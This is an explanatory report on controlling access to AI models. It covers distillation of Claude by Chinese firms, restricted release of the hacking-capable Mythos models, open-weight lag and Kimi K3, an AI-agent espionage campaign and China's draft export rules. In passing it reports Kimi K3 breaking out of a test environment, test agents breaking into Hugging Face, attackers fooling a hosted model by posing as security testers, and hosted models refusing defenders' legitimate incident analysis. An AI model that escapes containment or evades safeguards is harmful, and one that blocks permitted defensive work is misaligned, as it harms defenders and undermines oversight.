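### Distillation by Chinese AI companies

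Even if a provider keeps a model's weights secret, others can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers. This is called distillation. Developers often do it legitimately, on their own models or with permission. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing it without permission since February 2026.

The table shows the activity that Anthropic attributes to five of them. The daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's totals, on the assumption that activity lasted throughout the stated period.

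| Company and its models | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

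The other two companies used intermediaries. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models. It says the evidence suggests MiniMax set up the service to collect training data.

Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the responses to train several versions of Qwen. Written reasoning gives the new model intermediate steps to imitate as well as a final answer. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

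In ten days, Moonshot reportedly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It showed Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi and saved at least some of the answers for training.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to WDBO, and its chief executive supports stricter controls on Chinese AI. Outsiders cannot check the accounts or the training data. Anthropic can count exchanges from its own records, but it has less direct evidence of who ordered them and how much they improved the Chinese models.

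Anthropic says that, in its own research, distillation produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It did not publish how much any of their models improved. ChinaTalk estimates that following American companies saves China about six or seven months, but that includes the benefit of published research, espionage and other help, so distillation can account for only part of it.

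Distillation still weakens the case for hosting as a way to withhold abilities. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi all publish open-weight models. If they train those models on Claude's answers, a police force can eventually download a model with some of Claude's abilities but without the safeguards on Anthropic's servers.

A provider can make distillation harder. Anthropic now gives users summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, looks for networks of related accounts and blocks traffic that it identifies as distillation. Zhipu reportedly tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. It switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it considered less well protected. One company's safeguards may therefore not stop an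 ability from being copied if a rival offers a similar model with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Offering a model only to selected users seems to protect it better than trying to spot impostors among millions of customers, though it denies the model to many legitimate users.

### What the providers could stop, and what users kept

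| Case | What the provider could see | What it did | What remained out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Nothing the researchers did on their own machines | Said the use broke its licence | The model and any later version of it |
| GTG-1002 | The group's requests to Claude during the attacks | Banned accounts and warned victims | Data already stolen, and the software directing the attacks |
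| Electronic warfare software | The code and the targets in Taiwan | Banned accounts | Any code the user had saved, and a model on the user's own network |
| Law enforcement user of ChatGPT | Plans and status reports | Refused to help with the plan, then banned the account | The staff running the campaign, and other AI models |
| Distillation | Traffic from thousands of related accounts | Banned accounts and changed its safeguards | The answers already collected |

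Because Anthropic and OpenAI host their models, they had information that Meta never had, and they could use it to warn victims and improve their safeguards. But in most of these cases they acted only after the user had gained something. A ban is much more effective against someone who needs the model every day, such as an official producing daily briefings, than against someone who needs help building a tool once.

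The clearest example comes from Mali, where Anthropic says a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the feature that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the platform, because the agency runs it on its own computers with a downloadable AI model instead of Anthropic's hosted one.

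The published cases also leave out users whom the companies failed to catch and those who never used a hosted model. A careful intelligence agency has good reason to avoid hosted models, since American companies investigate such users and share their findings with the authorities. If Chinese state users disappear from future reports, they may have moved to models that nobody else can monitor.

Some Chinese state-linked users had not switched to local models by mid-2026, even though OpenAI says that China's strategy favoured them. OpenAI could not determine why the operators who attacked American AI used ChatGPT to do it. If they chose it because it wrote better English or produced better images, American companies still had something useful to withhold. If they used it just out of habit or convenience, a stricter ban would have done little more than make them spend time switching.

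## Restricted release of models that can attack computer networks

A developer can choose in advance who gets a model, instead of banning users after they have gained something from it. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, and AI companies now do it with models that can break into computer networks.

### What OpenAI learned from delaying GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write roughly a page of fairly coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), co-written by Dario Amodei, OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abuse on social media. It therefore released only a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that few would do so at first, giving everyone else time to discuss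 the consequences.

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced this refusal with a staged release. It published a model with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), 264 days after the announcement.

Meanwhile, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and asked other laboratories whether they had built the same thing. Four universities and institutes also studied the model:

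- **Would readers believe it?** Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had helped to select the GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million version's 6.72, so the last increase in size made little difference.
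- **Could extremists adapt it?** The Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
- **Could software detect its text?** OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of it. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.
- **Did anyone misuse it?** OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

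The fourth partner, the University of Texas, studied how well detectors worked after the model had further training, and the University of Oregon examined the model's biases.

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. OpenAI released the full model without a reliable defence against it. The final version seemed only slightly more convincing than the previous one, and OpenAI wanted to complete its test of staged release even though larger models were already out.

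MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called the delay in releasing GPT-2 a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. The results fit either view, since the delay may have prevented misuse, misuse may have gone unnoticed, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to spammers. The last explanation seems the most likely, because OpenAI expected more misuse once such models became more reliable.

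The delay in releasing GPT-2 showed that laboratories could coordinate for a few months. Hugging Face and the team behind a similar model, GROVER, also held back their largest versions. This did the public little harm, because hardly anyone needed GPT-2. Withholding a model that finds security flaws does more harm, because the people who have to fix the flaws need it too.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

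On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

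Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners so they could find and fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

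The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how dangerous the model was and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the Institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also tested it on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

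Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the first network in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

Neither network had staff watching for intruders. The model started with network access and was not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but the Institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Many organisations are weakly defended, so this was a good reason for caution even if the model posed little danger to a major bank.

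### How many flaws were found and how many were fixed

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The update gives no total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

Anthropic publishes more about its own scans of open-source software. By late May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in that software. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those that the model had rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as rated.

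Anthropic's dashboard tracks what happens after the company reports a flaw to the software's maintainers. Openwall (2026) copied the figures for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November, which cover flaws found by all Claude models.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
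| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number awaiting a patch tripled. Humans had not yet reviewed about 30,000 other possible flaws.

The backlog is somewhat less serious than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. Others describe minor flaws that can safely wait, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers had also patched serious flaws faster, fixing 75 (14%) of the 530 high or critical flaws reported by 22 May.

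Even so, people could not fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, who were already receiving many worthless bug reports written by AI, asked Anthropic to report more slowly. VulnCheck, a security company, counted only 202 fixed flaws about five months into the project. If its count is comparable with Anthropic's, maintainers made most of their fixes in the autumn.

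Companies that could repair their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and repairing code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was weaker than Mythos Preview and already generally available. Anthropic explains that these customers were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. For many organisations, having enough staff to make repairs probably mattered more than having the best model.

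In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the data odd. He complained that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because attackers would use them. The industry normally waits 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

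Anthropic tries to make up for the secrecy by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from its details. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code and check that they have not changed. This proves that Anthropic had recorded the finding by the date it published the hash, but outsiders can't judge how serious the finding is until the details are released.

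A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that could have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites and run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers fixed the library, but a device that nobody updates still has the flaw. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find what was fixed, so publishing a patch puts users who are slow to install it at greater risk.

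### How soon could attackers get a similar model?

Giving defenders early access to a model helps only if they install their fixes before attackers obtain a comparable model or the developer releases the original to everyone. Otherwise, attackers get the same capability while the flaws are still unpatched.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, gives the best public estimate of how much time defenders have. The Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models and looked for older closed models with similar results. It measured how far each open-weight model lagged by the time between its release and that of the matching closed model.

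| Open-weight model | Lag on 70 short tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Four months (level with Opus 4.6) | Level with Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five months (level with Opus 4.5) | Below Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |

The Institute concluded that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, whereas the gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The simulated attack gives weaker evidence than the short tasks because the Institute has only a few simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that test than a model that was not among the best of its time, so the seven-month figure describes GLM-5.2 better than open models in general.

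If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between early August and early November 2026. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. But the Institute warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will catch up with Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. Early evidence supports this caution. The Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in tests by British and American government evaluators but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at offensive tasks, according to The Decoder. Defenders may therefore have had longer than seven months.

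The Institute may also have slightly underrated the open models, because it did little to get the best performance out of them. Its estimate is based on when models came out, but an attacker still needs time to set one up and choose targets.

But open models can be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who doesn't care which company they rob might prefer 70 attempts with a weaker model to one with a stronger model.

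A rival's hosted model can also substitute for a restricted one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared almost immediately. It became the second model to complete a full simulated attack, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar benchmark scores as a reason to doubt Anthropic's alarm. Those scores show that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than it first seemed, but a second model with similar abilities does not make the first less dangerous. They also mean that Anthropic's restriction worked only as well as OpenAI's safeguards, and GTG-1002 had already shown that hackers can fool a hosted model by posing as security testers.

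### How Anthropic and OpenAI widened access

On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations to its Project Glasswing cybersecurity program, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly also received access (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

A week later the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Filters sent some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8, an older model. Members of Project Glasswing received a less restricted version, Mythos 5. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the filters were deliberately conservative and would also divert some legitimate security work (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)).

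*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) made a similar recommendation, to restrict particular dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. De Gregorio hoped developers could do this with open-weight models by publishing most of a model and controlling access to the offensive parts, but acknowledged that it would be technically difficult. A provider can restrict capabilities much more easily in a hosted model.

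OpenAI takes a similar approach. It gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs, studying malware and analyzing attacks. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, while vetted users could do more. Anthropic instead had a weaker model answer such requests from ordinary users.

There is little evidence that all this was safe. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 only 18 days later, relying on its new filters. The US government evidently had doubts, because on 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos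 5*.

Concerns about the models' cyber safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

Anthropic also did not wait for maintainers to finish their repairs. When it widened access in June, they had patched around 6% of the flaws it had reported. There is a reasonable case for going ahead, because other companies were developing similar models and more defenders could use the time that remained. But it meant that most of the fixes were still missing at the general release.

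In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. A partner's tool can also use the model to send customers a patch or a warning, without letting them ask the model for an attack program (TNW, 2026). This is probably safer than relying on filters alone, because the customer never writes instructions to the model. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, some of it for patching (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

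Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as they stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack programs | The same for critical systems such as power grids |
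| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. Organisations must also confirm that they have certain security controls, and Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do. These checks make it harder for criminals to get access, but a state intelligence agency can set up a security firm that looks genuine. Anthropic would then depend on noticing what the firm did with the model.

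### Who chooses the defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI now decide which security companies can use the most capable tools, and both profit from selling those tools. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can offer its customers something that a competitor without it cannot. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work.

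Defenders outside the United States are in a weaker position. All 11 named launch partners are American, although later expansions included organisations abroad. The June order showed that the US government could cut off a foreign hospital's or power company's access overnight. The government also helps to review every application for Specialized Access, so a European electricity company needs US cooperation to test its grid at that level.

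Anthropic's ban on users in China, Russia and Iran also shuts out people who defend networks there. A hospital in Tehran still benefits when maintainers fix a flaw in Linux, because the patch is public, but it can't use Mythos to search its own systems for flaws.

Small open-source projects mostly received bug reports at first, although their maintainers could apply for access. Since October, individual maintainers have been able to apply for Defense Access with a paid account, a government identity document and possibly a live photograph. These requirements are fairly easy to meet, except for maintainers who work under a pseudonym and don't want to reveal their identity. Access to Mythos also doesn't give maintainers more time to write patches, so the donations and credits may help them more.

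### Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face

Strict filters can also stop defenders in the middle of an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, Commey reports. The team first tried leading commercial models, which it did not name. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, which their safeguards treated as an attempted attack.

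The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines and finished the analysis. This also kept evidence of the break-in, which could contain passwords and other secrets, away from any outside company. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best American models on the AI Security Institute's tests, but it was good enough for this job and did not refuse it.

The case does not show how often filters block defenders, or how much time Hugging Face lost. Another hosted model might not have blocked the work. To measure how much filters slow defenders, researchers would need to give the same incidents to teams with different models and compare how long they took. Publishing the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Mythos would not necessarily have prevented the break-in, since the attackers were agents in an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards.

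Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of work. But even its two-day target is a long wait during a break-in, so an organisation would need to apply before anyone attacks it. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep the safeguards on hosted models and that defenders also keep a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted ones reject. Defenders can do this only if somebody publishes a good enough model, and in July Hugging Face relied on a Chinese company for one.

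## Kimi K3 and China's draft controls on exporting AI models

A much larger Chinese model soon overtook the one that Hugging Face had used. The Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. When NTIA reviewed the risks of open-weight models in 2024, one of its concerns was that American weights would reach China. K3 comes from a company in a closed autocracy, so the Chinese government did not need an American release to get it. Other authoritarian regimes could download the weights on the same day as everyone else.

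### Eleven days as a hosted model

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model in the world, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). It is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the model is divided into smaller networks, and K3 uses only 16 of its 896 for each token. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. This makes K3 cheaper to run than its size suggests, although the whole model still has to fit in memory.

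Moonshot said in its launch post on the Kimi website that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models Moonshot tested. K3 scored close to those two on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), but lagged in mathematics and hacking. Its safeguards were also weak. The Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of a test environment at the AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

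For the first eleven days, K3 was available only through a hosted service. This was formally a staged release, but safety does not seem to have been the reason. On launch day, before outsiders had time to test the model, Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It said it was using the time to settle technical details with the companies that would run K3. By contrast, OpenAI took almost nine months to release GPT-2 in full.

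K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes ten of them, and running the model takes more. A home computer can't do this, but an interior ministry's data center could. Chip controls don't prevent a Chinese ministry from using K3, because Huawei announced on the day of the release that its own chips could run it. Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, which rent out computing power outside China, also announced support that day, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026). A user without chips could rent K3 from any of these companies and try another if one closed the account.

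### What American companies can still withhold

Even the Chinese government could not recall K3 now, because copies would remain online. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, makes this point about open-weight models in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. An American company that keeps its own weights private has even less effect on K3, and decides only whether people can download a second model as well.

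The United States may have more influence over K3's successors. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, Digital Trends reports. If they are right, better protection against distillation and stricter enforcement of the chip controls could weaken or delay Moonshot's next model.

The Decoder suggests that K3's poor results in hacking and mathematics could be signs of distillation. This is plausible for hacking, because Fable passes some high-risk questions to an older Claude model, so a company copying Fable would have collected the older model's answers. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on these subjects. Moonshot says that new designs and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. If so, some of the company's progress would continue without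 any access to Claude.

### Who builds on Chinese open models?

Japan's government has helped pay for models that Japanese companies built on Chinese ones. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, received money from Geniac, the national AI programme. The model's configuration files showed that it was based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Geniac also funded a model from the Japanese company Abeja that is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on Qwen.

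According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, American businesses also account for 30 to 46% of companies' use of Chinese open-weight models through gateways such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many different models. This figure leaves out companies that run a model on their own machines.

Scientists' choices of model are easier to count because scientists report them in their papers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched about 21 million articles for research that used language models. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight family and 22% used Qwen. The share using Meta's Llama fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6%.

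Much of Qwen's popularity, however, comes from within China. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those that listed a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Researchers outside China therefore depend on these models much less than the overall figures suggest.

Unlike a customer of a hosted service, Rakuten can keep running its model whatever happens between Tokyo and Beijing, and it need not send its users' data to DeepSeek. But if it wants to build the next version on a better Chinese model, a Chinese company or official can refuse to provide one. Rakuten also inherits whatever DeepSeek trained into the model, including any political bias or hidden behaviour, which is hard to detect by inspecting the weights.

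China has started to build institutions for its AI models. On the day Moonshot launched K3, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with the UN Secretary-General present. Homeland Security News Wire argues that an organisation able to spread Chinese models abroad could also ration them. So far, anyone can download most of these models without joining any organisation.

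### An espionage campaign that ran mostly on DeepSeek

In October 2026, a spying group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China began using AI agents. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies the software as ARTEX, which the group used with DeepSeek and a second commercial language model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

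ARTEX gives a language model hacking tools, a shared record of its findings and a planner that divides the work among several agents. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used it against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026).

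Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the group broke into nine organisations and continued its work there. That is under 5% of the targets, but nine successes in 11 days may be plenty for an intelligence service. A human operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese at important points.

The operator also supplied material that DeepSeek could not have found by itself. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator provided a file from 2022 containing secret keys for the body's mail server. The body had probably never changed the keys, so the agent could use them to pose as an administrator and read people's mail. Changing the keys would have blocked this route whichever model the attackers used.

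The planning agents in one intrusion processed roughly 1.4 billion input tokens. At Moonshot's K3 price of $3 per million input tokens, that would cost about $4,200, which a state can easily afford.

The group may not have needed an open model, since ARTEX can apparently also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. But by using DeepSeek for most of the work, the group avoided the American companies that had exposed earlier campaigns. No provider could see what the group was doing if it downloaded DeepSeek. If it used DeepSeek's hosted service instead, a Chinese company could have seen the requests, but would have had to decide whether to act against a group that may work for the Chinese government.

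ARTEX shows why software is hard to recall. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate. Google's researchers have seen both spies and extortion gangs using it.

### What China proposed on 16 October

The day before Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of restricted exports, 23 of which concern AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of these 23 and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Chinese law firm. The table shows the main ones, as described in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026).

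| Area | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI that writes and disguises malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that helps find software flaws |
| Training data | Models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category | Models trained on "important data", one category below |
| Agents | High-performance agents used in those same sensitive systems | Other agents that plan, use tools or work together above set levels |
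| Large models | None | Weights, source code and designs of models above any of three thresholds |
| Speech and language | None | Voice identification, and translation of Chinese and minority languages, above set levels |
| Hardware | None | Some chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

The entry on speech and language covers technology that police can use for surveillance. Because these are export controls, a foreign government might need Beijing's permission to buy the strongest versions, but Chinese police would not. For the same reason, the ban on attack tools would not stop a group like Vapor Panda from using them in China against targets abroad.

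A large model needs a licence if it crosses any of the three thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026) checked which Chinese models were above them in October.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in training | None, since the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Activate only a small part of the model at a time |
| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen models | Build a slightly smaller model |
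| Among the world's top ten on a public ranking | Depends on the ranking | Hard to avoid, since a single narrow measure may be enough |

The first threshold, 10²⁶ operations, matches the one in the American Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. It is poorly suited to Chinese models. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters would reach it after about 6 trillion tokens. The parameter threshold still covers K3.

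Two of the draft's exemptions determine how much it would change. The first covers technology that is already public, so the controls would not apply to K3's published weights. ChinaTalk points out that this gives other developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The second concerns later models, for which the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences when a company releases its work openly. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes this as "immediate approval upon filing". *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says it is unclear what that would mean in practice.

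The second exemption, for hosted services, would let foreigners keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or an API, but a company would need a licence to install it on servers abroad. Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres overseas might get that licence automatically. These rules would steer foreign users towards servers that Chinese companies control. Those companies could monitor their customers and cut them off, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but they would answer to the Chinese government, so a dissident's employer or a rival country's ministry would have good reason to avoid them.

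### From consultation to final rules

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or letting a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement also applies to exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of China attaching temporary registration to a draft list, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing model weights.

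The consultation closed on 15 November. On 17 November the *Global Times* still described the measures as proposed, and so did the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December. The registration requirement is in force, but the new bans and licences will not take effect before the ministries issue the final list.

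### What Chinese developers changed

Several developers adjusted their models without waiting for final rules. Ding and Anderson describe four cases:

- **Alibaba** released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights.
- **Tencent** reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.
- **Moonshot** did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- **Z.AI**, also known as Zhipu, reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August.

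Z.AI acted two months before the ministries published their draft, so the draft cannot have been its reason. But officials had already been talking to developers. Webster recounts a July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. Those discussions did not stop the release of K3's weights later that month, the largest open release so far.

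Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from the training data balances cost and effect well but isn't perfect. A determined group could teach the model some of the missing skills, or download the original K3, since Moonshot can't replace copies on other people's machines with the filtered version.

### Safety, leverage or business?

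Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking and biological abilities would eventually be strong enough that they could do real harm. Tencent's changes to Hy4 and the proposed ban on attack tools both fit that concern. Chinese officials also have reason to worry about open models, since foreign hackers can use them to attack Chinese hospitals and power stations.

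But safety concerns can't explain the whole list. Most entries on chips and computing clusters protect commercial secrets, and a model could need a licence just because it ranks among the ten most used in the world. If officials mainly feared misuse, they would have little reason to promise automatic licences for publishing weights, the form of export that nobody can reverse.

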